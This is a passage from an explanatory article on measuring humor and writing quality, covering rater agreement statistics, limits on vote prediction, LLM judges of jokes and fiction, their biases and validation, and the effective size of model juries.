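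The 25% figure for chance unanimity assumes that raters had only two options. HumorGen's instructions told people to vote for the joke they found funnier and described no way to declare a tie. If raters had also had a tie button and had chosen among the three options at random, chance unanimity would have been 11%, and the observed 31.7% would have been far above chance.

The choice of jokes and raters also affected the level of agreement. The researchers curated pairs in which both jokes were good, and raters would surely agree more about a good joke and a terrible one. They also picked their three raters from 12 master's students in computer science or AI, partly because those three agreed with other raters on a practice set. This is a sensible way to exclude careless people, but it also removes some of the variety in taste, so a randomly chosen panel might have agreed even less.

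Krippendorff's alpha is a common way to correct for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is how often two raters disagree about the same item and $D_e$ is how often two votes picked at random from the whole pool would differ. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose two raters label 100 texts as "joke" or "not a joke" and agree on 80. If each label gets half of all the votes, two random votes differ half the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. If 90% of the votes are "joke", two random votes differ only 18% of the time, and alpha is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance, even though the raters still agree on 80% of the texts.

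HumorGen reports an alpha of 0.412 and calls it moderate agreement. That number covers the three people and the model judge, so it doesn't measure agreement among the people alone. It is also too high for the percentages. When three people split two to one, one of the three pairings of raters still agrees, so two of these raters agreed on about 54% of comparisons on average. If each vote counts as left or right, that gives an alpha of at most about 0.09. Adding the model judge, which matched 52.4% of the individual human votes, lowers it to about 0.07.

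The likely explanation is in HumorRank, which has the same two authors. There, three people compared 90 pairs of jokes, with ties allowed, and their alpha was 0.416 without any model judge. But the researchers recorded each vote as the name of the model that wrote the winning joke. A rater choosing between a joke by GPT-5 and one by Kimi K2 can give only two of the nine names, so two coin-flippers still agree half the time. Alpha's chance rate, however, comes from the pool of all the votes. If nine names are equally common, two random votes differ 89% of the time, and the coin-flippers get

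$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.5}{0.89} \approx 0.44$$

which is higher than the real raters' 0.416. This calculation ignores ties, and the coin-flippers' score would be lower if some names came up much more often than others. In HumorGen, one model appears in 45 of the 60 pairs, and coin-flippers coded by name would get about 0.39. If the researchers used the same coding there, that would explain how votes so close to chance produced an alpha of 0.412. Neither alpha is good evidence of a shared sense of humor. Recording the votes as left or right would fix the problem.

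Entropy measures how spread out the answers to one item are. If a share $p_i$ of the raters gives answer $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A unanimous panel has an entropy of 0, an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1, and an even split among five answers has an entropy of about 2.3. Unlike alpha, entropy is calculated for each joke, so a project can use it to find the jokes that divide people. This requires a fairly large panel, because three people choosing between two jokes can only be unanimous or split two to one, which gives every pair an entropy of either 0 or 0.92. Entropy also ignores the order of the answers. On a five-point scale, it is 1 whether raters split evenly between 1 and 5 or between 3 and 4. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) distinguishes these cases.

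### Separating private taste from noise

A large variance still doesn't reveal why people disagreed. Suppose some raters score a set of jokes, and the project first subtracts each rater's average so that generous and stingy raters are comparable. Each remaining score has three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{shared taste} + \text{private taste} + \text{noise}$$

A rater's score for a joke combines shared taste, private taste and noise. Shared taste is how much people in general like the joke, private taste is how far the rater's stable opinion differs from that, and noise is whatever would change if the rater answered again. If the three parts are independent, the variance of the scores is the sum of their variances. Suppose these are 0.3 for shared taste, 0.3 for private taste and 0.2 for noise.

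Averaging over *n* raters leaves the shared part alone and divides the other two by *n*. The reliability of the average, meaning the fraction of its variance that comes from shared taste, is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.5/n}$$

The reliability of the panel's average rating is 0.38 for one rater, 0.64 for three and 0.94 for 25. Another panel of 25 would therefore rank the jokes in almost the same order. Individual raters still disagree substantially, because adding raters doesn't weaken anyone's private taste. Shared taste accounts for only half of the variance in any one person's stable opinions (0.3 out of 0.6), so even perfect knowledge of the crowd's average would leave the other half unexplained.

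Now suppose that another group has no private taste at all, and that all of the remaining 0.5 is noise. If everyone rates each joke once, the two groups look identical:

| | Private taste 0.3, noise 0.2 | Private taste 0, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability with 3 raters | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Reliability with 25 raters | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Correlation between two raters | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Correlation between one rater's first and second scores | 0.75 | 0.38 |

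The two groups differ only in the last row, which requires people to rate the same joke twice. Adding more raters can't replace these repeat ratings, because each new person's ratings also mix private taste with noise. The difference matters because a personalized system could serve the group on the left much better than a general one could, but it would have no individual tastes to learn in the group on the right.

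In the 2021 joke project, Meaney and colleagues had 20 people rate each text. Agreement on funniness was low (0.124), but the average rating was still usable. If 0.124 is roughly the reliability of one person's rating, an average over 20 people has a reliability of about 0.74. They also asked entrants to predict which jokes were controversial, meaning that the variance of their ratings exceeded a threshold. Entrants found this harder than detecting jokes, perhaps partly because the variance includes noise, which no software can predict from the text.

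When questions are repeated, a rater who remembers giving a joke 4 out of 5 may give it 4 again just to be consistent, which makes noise look like private taste. Hiding the repeats among new jokes and waiting a week or so should help. But a joke may be less funny the second time. The correlation in the table doesn't change if every joke loses the same amount, but if puns lose more than stories, and the difference varies from person to person, some real taste will look like noise. Pictures are easier to repeat because they depend less on surprise.

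Psychologists have done this with faces. In *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2006), Johannes Hönekopp argued that researchers had misread high reliability figures for average ratings, like the 0.94 in the example above, as proof that people share a standard of facial beauty. In three experiments with repeated ratings, he found that private taste was about as strong as shared taste, as in that example. How much counts as private depends partly on whether a rater's tendency to score all faces high or low is treated as taste, and Hönekopp calculated it both ways.

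The balance between shared and private taste depends on the kind of picture. Edward Vessel and Nava Rubin (2010), in *Beauty and the Beholder*, found that people had consistent preferences among both photographs of real scenes and abstract images, but agreed with each other much less about the abstract images. Because each person was consistent, most of that extra disagreement must have come from private taste rather than noise. Vessel and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger Shared Taste for Natural Aesthetic Domains than for Artifacts of Human Culture*, found more agreement about faces and landscapes than about architecture and works of art. An average rating is therefore a better guide to whether one person will like a landscape photograph than whether they will like a painting. These results are about pictures, and the balance could be quite different for jokes.

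### What 25 raters per answer can show

A project with a fixed budget has to choose between more items and more raters per item. Spreading the votes over many jokes is usually better for finding out which of two systems a crowd prefers, since each vote then tests a new joke as well as a new person. But the project needs many opinions on each joke to find out which ones divide people.

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected many ratings of each answer instead of covering more answers. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 real chatbot requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For each of 50 requests, raters scored 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of answers. Every answer and every pair got 25 raters, which produced 31,250 judgments (18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons). With three raters per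 answer, the same number of ratings would have covered 6,250 answers instead of 750.

The panel often disagreed on the comparisons, and on some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. Jiang and colleagues then checked how well automatic scores tracked the average human rating. They tested six reward models, four model judges and 56 ordinary language models, using how predictable each answer was to a language model as that model's score. For all three kinds, the scores correlated less with human ratings on the answers that people disagreed about most, and also among answers that people had rated about equally good.

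Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers train these models mostly on examples where people agree, so the models do worse on contested ones. That is plausible, but correlations would probably fall even if the models were equally accurate everywhere. Answers that divide people tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, so their averages differ less and there is less variation for a model to predict. Suppose the true averages have a variance of 0.3 over all the answers but only 0.03 among the contested ones, and a model's scores equal the true averages plus an error with a variance of 0.3 on both sets. With 25 raters per answer and the noise from the earlier example, the model's correlation with the panel would be 0.68 on the full set and 0.23 on the contested answers.

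The contested sets were also small. For the ratings, they ranged from 15 answers (the top 2% by entropy) to 120 (the top 16%). Jiang and colleagues got similar results when they selected the sets in other ways, but those sets would also tend to have a narrower range of averages. A fairer test would split the 25 raters into two groups at random and see how well one group's averages predict the other's on the same contested answers. If the correlation between the two groups fell as much as the models' did, the models would have no special problem with disagreement.

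For comparisons, the measure of disagreement has an odd feature. Jiang and colleagues count each tie as half a vote for the more popular answer:

$$\text{disagreement} = 1 - \frac{\text{votes for the more popular answer} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all votes}}$$

If 12 people prefer A, 8 prefer B and 5 call it a tie, disagreement is 0.42. An even split produces the highest possible value, 0.5. But the result is also 0.5 if all 25 people say the two answers are equally good, so a panel that agrees completely gets the same score as one divided into two camps. This doesn't matter for finding pairs without a clear winner, but a system that should offer different answers to different people must distinguish between the two cases.

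### The limit on predicting votes

Disagreement also limits how accurate any automatic judge can be. Suppose that in every pair of jokes, 65% of people prefer one joke, and a program has to guess how one unknown person voted. If it always guesses the more popular joke, it will be right 65% of the time. Guessing the other joke on some pairs would lower its accuracy, because that guess is right only 35% of the time. So no program given only the two jokes can exceed 65% accuracy in the long run.

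If the split varies between pairs, the highest possible accuracy is the average share of votes on the larger side. For instance, when half the pairs split 90–10 and half split 50–50, the limit is 70%. A score of 64% on human votes could therefore be close to the limit for one set of jokes and well below it for another.

The 65% figure is also realistic. If 65% of people prefer one joke in every pair, three random raters will be unanimous 0.65³ + 0.35³ = 31.75% of the time, which matches HumorGen's 31.7%. If the splits varied from pair to pair, the same rate of unanimity would imply a limit below 65%. But with only 60 pairs, sampling error means the limit could be anywhere from about 50% to 75%.

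When a program predicts the majority's choice, the limit on its accuracy rises with the size of the panel. If people split 65–35 on every pair, a program that always picks the more popular joke will match the majority of a three-person panel 72% of the time and the majority of a 25-person panel 94% of the time. The program makes the same choices in both cases, so a developer can raise a judge's reported accuracy just by hiring more raters.

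Dropping ties also raises the limit on how accurately a model can predict votes. Tikhonov and Ivanov's model correctly predicted 77% of Humor Arena votes after they removed every "both good" and "both bad". If that figure also holds for new votes, the more popular joke must have won at least 77% of the remaining votes on average, well above what HumorGen's panel suggests. People who chose "both" probably had the weakest preferences. If they had been forced to pick one joke, the votes would have been closer to even and the model would probably have been less accurate.

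A program can exceed the limit only if it has information about the voter. If voters fall into two groups with firm, opposing preferences, information about which group a person belongs to could raise accuracy to 100%. But even a complete record of someone's past votes won't help if everyone leans slightly toward the same joke.

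## Building a model judge and testing it against people

A project can use human votes to build an automatic judge, to test one, or both. Training a policy takes far more scores than a panel of readers could supply. An automatic judge can supply enough, but the policy will learn from its inaccurate scores as readily as from its accurate ones.

### Four ways to build a judge

The quickest way to build a judge is to give a general language model an instruction such as "Choose the caption that is funnier", perhaps with a few solved examples. Developers can try to steer it with a rubric. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) wrote several competing prompts for *LitBench*, a test of judges for fiction. In one, the model had to compare imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight. In another, it had to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, which is a question about an audience rather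 than quality. The researchers kept whichever prompt worked best for each family of models.

Rubrics seem to add little for creative writing. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 263 pairs of creative texts, with and without a rubric. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points for seven of the judges, and GPT-5.2's rose from 52.7% to 57.2%. But on one set of research reports, a rubric raised average accuracy from 55% to 71%. A rubric for a report can list things to look for, while an instruction like "reward originality" leaves the judge to decide what is original.

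The third option is a Bradley-Terry reward model. It scores each text separately, so 16 responses need only 16 readings and their order can't affect the scores. A judge that compares texts side by side would need 120 comparisons to cover every pair, or 240 to cover each pair in both orders.

It is worth having a model judge compare each pair of texts in both orders, to see whether its verdict depends on position. Chen and colleagues did this and counted how often a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times. On creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 did so on 10.6% of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 46% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62%. Each contradiction counts as half right, which pulls accuracy toward 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58% overall, so it must have agreed with the human experts on about 72% of the minority of pairs, roughly a hundred, where its verdict stayed the same. Kimi-K2.6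 was far more consistent but scored 56%, and only about 57% of its consistent verdicts matched the experts'.

Finally, developers can train a judge to write out its reasons before it decides. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a typical recipe for stories. Examples first teach the model the format of the task, which is to compare two continuations on several qualities and then name a winner. Reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that match human preferences and the consensus of stronger models. Writing an analysis for every verdict makes the judge slower, but developers can read its reasons.

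### The New Yorker caption contest

The best-studied test of a humor judge comes from The New Yorker's weekly contest, in which readers caption a cartoon. In 2023, Jack Hessel and colleagues turned the contest into a set of tests for AI. In the matching test, a model picks which of five captions belongs to a cartoon. This test has a ground truth, because people wrote the other four captions for different cartoons. In the ranking test, the model picks the funnier of two captions for the same cartoon. *Anamnesis* (2026) reproduces an example with the choices "It comes with sub-par schools but a world-class trauma center" and "If we time it right, I can get you in this house today." The answer key lists the second, but only because of how people judged the two captions.

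In *Humor in AI* (2024), Zhang, Jain and colleagues released more than 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from eight years of New Yorker cartoon caption contests. Visitors to the rating site had rated each caption funny (3 points), somewhat funny (2) or unfunny (1). The researchers then showed judges one caption from a contest's top ten and one ranked between 1,000 and 1,009. GPT-4 Turbo chose the higher-ranked caption about 67% of the time, and individual crowd workers did so about 61% of the time. When judges instead compared all ten top captions with all ten lower ones, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose to as much as 77.5%, probably because one odd caption matters less in a group of ten. The magazine's former cartoon editor was right 94% of the time on these groups, while crowd workers did no better than they had with pairs.

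General progress in AI didn't help much over the next year. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 scored 67.0% on such pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4%. They then improved GPT-4o's judgments in three ways.

First, they corrected the written cartoon descriptions that GPT-4o worked from, since 89 of the 379 machine-written ones contained errors. One described a turtle facing a snake when the cartoon showed two snakes, one of them swallowing a calf-like animal. Fixing the descriptions raised the final model's accuracy from 81.3% to 84.7%.

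Second, they had another model, o1-preview, explain why each caption was supposed to be funny. A humor expert found that more than 85% of its explanations captured the joke.

The third change was to fine-tune GPT-4o (continue its training) on the crowd's choices, using 5,580 pairs from 279 contests. They tested it on 100 other contests, with both the usual pairs and harder ones that set a caption ranked in the 30s against one ranked between 300 and 309:

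| Judge | Top 10 vs. 1,000s | 30s vs. 300s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with explanations | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with explanations | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| Five experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The best result on the easier pairs was 82.4% in the February 2025 preprint and 84.7% in the version published that November.

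Telling the model whose taste to imitate did little to improve its score. Zhou and colleagues tried eleven personas, including New Yorker readers, a literature student and Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the contest and is one of the paper's authors. GPT-4o scored 73.5% both as Mankoff and with no persona. The best persona, a female lawyer in her fifties, scored 76.5%, but with about 200 pairs per persona, a three-point difference could easily be chance. The computer science student persona made the same choices as the other personas 88% of the time. A model that can talk like a New Yorker reader can't necessarily predict what those readers will find funny, though it learned a good deal from a few thousand of their actual choices.

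### How hard is a top-10 against rank-1000 pair?

A contest attracts about 6,000 captions, so the one ranked 1,000th still places above five-sixths of them. The top ten average only 1.82 points, just short of "somewhat funny", compared with 1.21 for all captions. The test therefore doesn't compare very funny captions with very bad ones.

Still, the labels are probably reliable. The rating site shows promising captions more often, so the top 5% average 821 ratings each, the bottom half about 85, and captions in between, such as the 1,000th, roughly 100. A second crowd of the same kind would seldom reverse the order of a top-ten caption and one from the 1,000s, so the highest possible accuracy in predicting the crowd's ranking is well above 85%, although a single voter's reaction is much harder to predict.

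The harder pairs are a better guide to how a judge will perform in training, where it has to choose among several jokes that one model wrote for the same prompt. Captions ranked 30th and 300th are both in the top 5%, and on these the fine-tuned model's lead over chance is 13 points, compared with 35 on the easier pairs in the first column.

The comparison with experts is also less exact than it looks in the table. The five experts judged one pair of each kind from each of 50 contests, so their majority score of 84.0% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Their easier pairs always used the top-ranked caption, while the model's used any of the top ten. The experts were also asked to pick the funniest caption, not the one the crowd had preferred, so an expert who missed a pair may simply have had different taste. The fine-tuned model matches the experts at predicting this crowd's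 preferences, which is what Zhou and colleagues trained it to do, but these labels can't be used to tell whether it judges humor as well as the experts do.

Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, trained a judge to work from the image itself. It learns to describe the scene, find what is odd about it, work out how each caption makes sense of the oddity, and then choose a caption. In one training example, a giant amoeba occupies an airplane seat, and the matching caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." During reinforcement learning, the model earned extra reward for accurate observation and good style, but only when its final answer was right. The largest version scored 76.1% on Hessel and colleagues' ranking test. Zhou and colleagues sampled their pairs differently, so comparing this score with their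 84.7% doesn't show which method is better.

### Two tests of fiction judges

Fiction judges have produced results that look contradictory. On *LitBench*, the best prompted judge agreed with readers 73% of the time and the best trained judges 78%. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, report 52.7% for standard reward models, 53.9% for prompted judges and 81.8% for a reward model that reasons first. Chance is 50% on both tests, but they have little else in common:

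| | *LitBench* | *Beyond Correctness* |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Stories that people posted on Reddit | Texts by 20 language models, from poems to product manuals |
| Test pairs | 2,480 | 1,200 English, 600 Chinese |
| Labels | Upvotes | Scores from 0 to 3 by trained annotators |
| Which pairs count | Upvotes differ by at least 25%, and the winner appeared later | Scores differ by at least 1, and two of three annotators agree |
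| Length | Longer and shorter stories win equally often | No large differences within a pair |
| Trained judges | Learned from the same forum's votes | Learned from other data |

The last row probably explains most of the gap between 78% and 52.7%. Fein and colleagues trained their judges on 43,827 pairs from the same forum as the test pairs, while Ying and colleagues tested ready-made reward models, one of them built for mathematics. Fein and colleagues also tested their best judge on five other preference datasets. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four, about as low as the standard models in *Beyond Correctness*.

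Ying and colleagues argue instead that reward models mostly learn to spot serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies and clear departures from the prompt. Their test excluded responses with such flaws, about 15% of the total. This may be part of the explanation, but showing it would require scoring the same judges on unfiltered pairs too, because this test also differs in its texts, annotators and languages from the ones on which reward models do well.

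For prompted judges, part of the gap between 73% and 53.9% arises because the first figure is the best model's score and the second is an average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on *LitBench*, the highest of ten models, which averaged 67%. The 53.9% is the average of 14 models, the best of which scored 68.7% in English. The best judges therefore differ by about four points, and the averages by 13.

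How researchers select pairs also affects what a judge learns. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their data, the longer story won 65% of the time. A small model they trained on 1.03 million pairs without correcting for length leveled off at 70% accuracy and nearly always chose the longer story. Another, trained on 395,000 pairs without controlling for when each story appeared, leveled off at 65%, presumably because older stories have had more time to collect votes. Training on the smaller, cleaner dataset produced better results than either. Well-known authors and good timing still attract upvotes, so even the clean labels only partly reflect the story itself.

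The 81.8% figure needs the most caution. It is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. Another model of the same size and family, which also reasons before deciding, scored 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese. Across both languages, the three reasoning reward models average about 65%. The figure for standard models is uncertain too, because two of the four have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

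Ying and colleagues also emphasize that judges' scores vary widely between genres. One judge scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But the poetry test may contain only eleven pairs of poems, since 18.2% is two out of eleven and nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one-eleventh. With so few pairs, a judge choosing at random would often score 36% or 64%.

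Newer models haven't solved this test. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reported accuracies between 51% and 64% on 263 pairs from *Beyond Correctness* when models judged without a rubric. GPT-5.2 scored 53%, below the much smaller Qwen3-32B at 62% to 64%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about six points, but there is no sign that a stronger general model is automatically a better judge of writing.

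### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning has helped in some experiments and hurt in others. On *LitBench*, a trained judge that answered with a single letter scored 78%, and a version that first wrote out an analysis scored 72%. Fein and colleagues trained the second version to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations, so it may have learned to write plausible criticism that had little to do with what Reddit's readers liked. In *Beyond Correctness*, one reasoning reward model did much better than the rest, but among prompted judges, reasoning ability barely correlated with accuracy (0.08).

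In the caption experiments, explanations raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 5.3 points, well beyond sampling error. The evidence is mixed for a prompted GPT-4o. In one comparison, o1-preview's explanations raised its accuracy from 73% to 76%, while its own explanations lowered it to 71%. But the prompted model in the table above scored only 71.3% with o1-preview's explanations.

The difference may arise because a caption often depends on a pun or an allusion, and a judge that misses it can't tell whether the caption is funny until an explanation supplies it. Most readers can follow a short story without help, so an analysis of one mainly adds opinions, and a general model's opinions may differ from the audience's. If this is right, reasoning should help most with material that is hard to understand and least where people understand a text equally well but differ in how much they like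 it. None of these studies tested this directly.

Six general models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, rated the creativity of 992 AI-generated images and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches without seeing any human ratings. Their scores correlated with people's at 0.57 to 0.68 for the images and 0.29 to 0.68 for the sketches. The models' written reasoning showed how they weighed originality against quality, but it didn't bring their scores closer to the human ones. The correlations are encouraging, but they measure agreement about how creative a picture is, not how much people like it. A high correlation is also easier to reach with a collection that runs from dull to inventive than with a set of similarly creative pictures.

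### Funny answers to the wrong question

An accuracy figure can hide mistakes that no human judge would make. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, found one with Oogiri, the Japanese game of comic answers. They collected several answers to each of 200 prompts, including the most popular human answer, a deliberately serious one and an irrelevant one. The irrelevant answer was a winning joke from some other prompt. Four Japanese speakers and three language models then scored each answer from 0 to 4 for funniness:

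| Judge | Best human answer | Serious answer | Irrelevant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.56 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.64 | 1.40 | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.36 | 1.33 | 3.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.78 | 1.33 | 2.18 |

People found the irrelevant answers even less funny than the serious ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the irrelevant answers almost as high as the best ones. All three models gave the serious answers low scores, so they could tell a joke from a plain statement. The models seem to have scored the irrelevant answers on whether they sounded like jokes, without accounting for whether they answered the prompt.

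Including relevance in the rubric did not prevent this. Gemini gave the irrelevant answers an average relevance score of 3.2 out of 4, while people gave them 0.9. Gemini may have invented a connection to the prompt, which is easy to do with a surreal joke. Adding "the joke must fit the prompt" to the instructions won't help if the judge rates irrelevant answers as relevant.

Across all the answers, the models' funniness scores correlated with people's at only 0.17 to 0.27, though noise in the human scores, with four raters per answer, lowers these figures somewhat. Sakabe and colleagues also found that people's funniness scores correlated mainly with whether they could relate to the answer, while the models' scores correlated mainly with novelty. Irrelevant answers are novel, which may be why the models scored them highly.

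### A preference for machine writing

In the same experiment, GPT-4.1 also seemed biased toward machine-written jokes in general. It gave its own Oogiri answers an average of 2.90 and Gemini's 2.95, both above the best human answers at 2.64. People gave the same three groups 1.62, 1.80 and 2.56. The bias doesn't seem to be self-preference, in which a model favors its own output, because GPT-4.1 scored Gemini's answers slightly higher than its own. *HumorRank* found a narrower bias when testing judges for a joke tournament. Some favored jokes by models from their own family, and the researchers excluded those judges.

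*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests model judges of stories on 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so guessing gives 25%. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, picked the preferred story 66.3% of the time. Several reward models scored below 25%, and one scored only 14.9%, which means they systematically favored rejected stories. Existing judges did much worse when the preferred story was by a person and the others were by models. Xia and colleagues conclude that reward models tend to favor machine-written stories, and that this helps explain why models don't learn to write like people.

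The conclusion is plausible, but the human story was always the right answer in the mixed groups, so a judge that always picked it would get a perfect score regardless of quality. A fair measure of bias would also include cases where readers preferred the machine's story, as the general readers in an earlier section often did. The answer key also started from rankings by four language models. People checked the result and took over completely only when the models strongly disagreed.

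Xia and colleagues' own reward model, StoryReward, scored 75.0% and did better on human stories. That may be partly because it learned to detect human authorship, since about 30,000 of its 100,000 training pairs set a human story against a version that a language model had deliberately made worse. A second experiment is more convincing because one model wrote all the stories. Annotators ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and each reward model picked the story it scored highest. *StoryAlign* reports that StoryReward's pick was the worse one in less than 30% of head-to-head comparisons with other reward models.

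### Validating a judge before using it

A developer should test a judge on new items of the kind it will have to score. Splitting the data by cartoon or prompt, as Zhou and colleagues did, keeps captions for the same cartoon from appearing in both the training and test sets. But it doesn't show whether the judge works on other material. The *LitBench* judge's performance, for example, fell to around 50% elsewhere. If a judge will be used to train a joke-writing model, the test set should include that model's jokes, with new votes from the target audience.

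The test should also include pairs on which people were almost evenly split. A developer can sort the pairs by how evenly people split and report accuracy separately for lopsided, moderate and close ones. Close pairs require a large sample. At an accuracy of around 60%, 100 pairs give a margin of error of about ten points, and reducing it to three points takes about 1,000 pairs. The judge should see every pair in both orders, and the developer should report how often its verdict changed.

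Deliberately bad controls are easy to make. Sakabe and colleagues' irrelevant answers are a good example, because each was a joke that had succeeded elsewhere but didn't fit the prompt. Other controls could be a joke without its punchline, a serious answer or a familiar joke padded to twice its length. A judge should reject nearly all of these, and one that doesn't is unsafe to train against, whatever its average accuracy. A judge that does reject them may still be unable to predict which of two sound jokes an audience will prefer.

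Researchers should then break down the results by language, genre, type of reader and whether a person or a machine wrote the text. An overall figure of 79% would have hidden the best reasoning judge's eight-point difference between English and Chinese. Comparisons between human and machine writing should include enough pairs where the human text won and enough where the machine text won. Researchers should also give the sample sizes of small groups, so that readers don't generalize about poetry from eleven poems.

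Finally, the judge's score needs a human ceiling measured on the same pairs, with the same question and audience. In Fein and colleagues' last experiment, the judge picked the best and worst of 64 machine-written stories for each of 40 prompts, and 10 to 13 people then chose between the two. They agreed with the judge 56.4% of the time, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much readers disagreed with each other. If readers split about 56–44 on a typical pair, the judge found the more popular story almost every time, but if they split 80–20, it did so only about 61% of the time. Dividing a larger panel in two, as suggested earlier for Infinity-Chat, would distinguish these cases.

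## Combining model judges into a jury

A developer whose judge makes too many mistakes can have several models vote instead. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when this should help. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of picking the joke that the audience prefers, and the judges make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right 78% of the time with three judges and 90% of the time with nine. If one judge favors long jokes, the others will usually outvote it.

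The benefit disappears if the judges all make the same mistakes, because nine identical votes contain no more information than one. Voting can also make the result worse. If nine independent judges each have a 40% chance of picking the audience's favorite, the majority will pick it only 27% of the time. This is a risk with taste, since several reward models in the StoryAlign test chose the preferred story less often than random guessing would.

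### The effective number of judges

Real juries fall somewhere between nine independent judges and nine copies of one judge. To find out where, researchers give the judges items with known answers and record a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct answer. They then calculate *r*, the average correlation between two judges' records. If each judge's errors have variance σ², the average over *k* judges has variance

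$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1+(k-1)r\bigr)$$

The average over *n* independent judges has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If *r* is the average correlation between judges' errors, nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges when *r* is 0 and to a single judge when *r* is 1. As a jury grows, its effective number of independent judges approaches 1/*r*, so a jury with *r* = 0.5 is never equivalent to more than two independent judges.

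Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct (a gold label). The average correlation was 0.391, so the effective number was

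$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Juries of five drawn from the nine judges were already equivalent to 1.96 independent judges on average, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6.

The jury's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the jury, in one case by 84.2% to 77.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli also tried more elaborate ways to combine the votes, such as weighting judges by their accuracy, but no method that worked reliably closed more than 11% of the gap.

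Some correlation is unavoidable, because a confusing item can mislead many judges at once. In Kohli's data, ten human answers drawn at random for each item were worth 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. Since the draws were independent, that correlation can only arise because some items divide people more than others. The correlation between models, 0.391, is far higher, so contested items probably explain only a small part of it.

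### What counts as an error of taste

Funniness has no gold label, so a judge's choice of joke is wrong only relative to a stated target, such as the majority choice of New Yorker readers. If all nine judges pick the joke about the orange juice carton, they may be right for British readers but wrong for readers elsewhere. The same jury can therefore have a different effective number of independent judges for each audience.

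The number of people who vote on each pair also affects how independent the judges appear. Suppose 65% of an audience prefers one joke in every pair, and each of nine judges picks that joke 80% of the time, with independent errors. Measured against the audience's true favorite, the error correlation *r* is 0 and the jury is worth nine independent judges. Measured against one person's vote, *r* rises to about 0.34 and the jury appears to be worth only 2.4, because most of the judges are wrong together whenever that person prefers the less popular joke. Measured against the majority vote of 25 people, the jury appears to be worth about 4.7. A low effective number of judges on a humor test could therefore result from having too few human raters.

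### Counting votes as evidence

Correlated errors also make comparisons between systems look more certain than they are. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built a jury of ten judges from five open models, each given two styles of prompt. On 1,133 pairs of chatbot answers with trusted labels, *r* was 0.206 and the jury provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges.

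They then compared two ways of testing whether one set of answers was better than another. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes. One test treated each vote as a separate observation, and the other treated each pair as one observation. In one example, the same 1,000 votes gave a z-score of 2.03 under the first test and 1.52 under the second. A z-score has to exceed 1.96 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so only the first test found a significant difference. This happened in 28% of the 100-pair samples from one category of questions, but in at most 2% of those from mathematics.

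The labels did favor one set of answers in this experiment, so the first test's conclusion was correct, but it rested on too little evidence. At *r* = 0.206, treating ten votes per pair as independent understates the variance by a factor of 2.85. With two equally good systems, this would raise the rate of false wins from 5% to about 25%. A humor leaderboard with thousands of model votes on a hundred jokes has the same weakness, and adding jokes would help much more than adding judges.

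### An experiment with Cards Against Humanity

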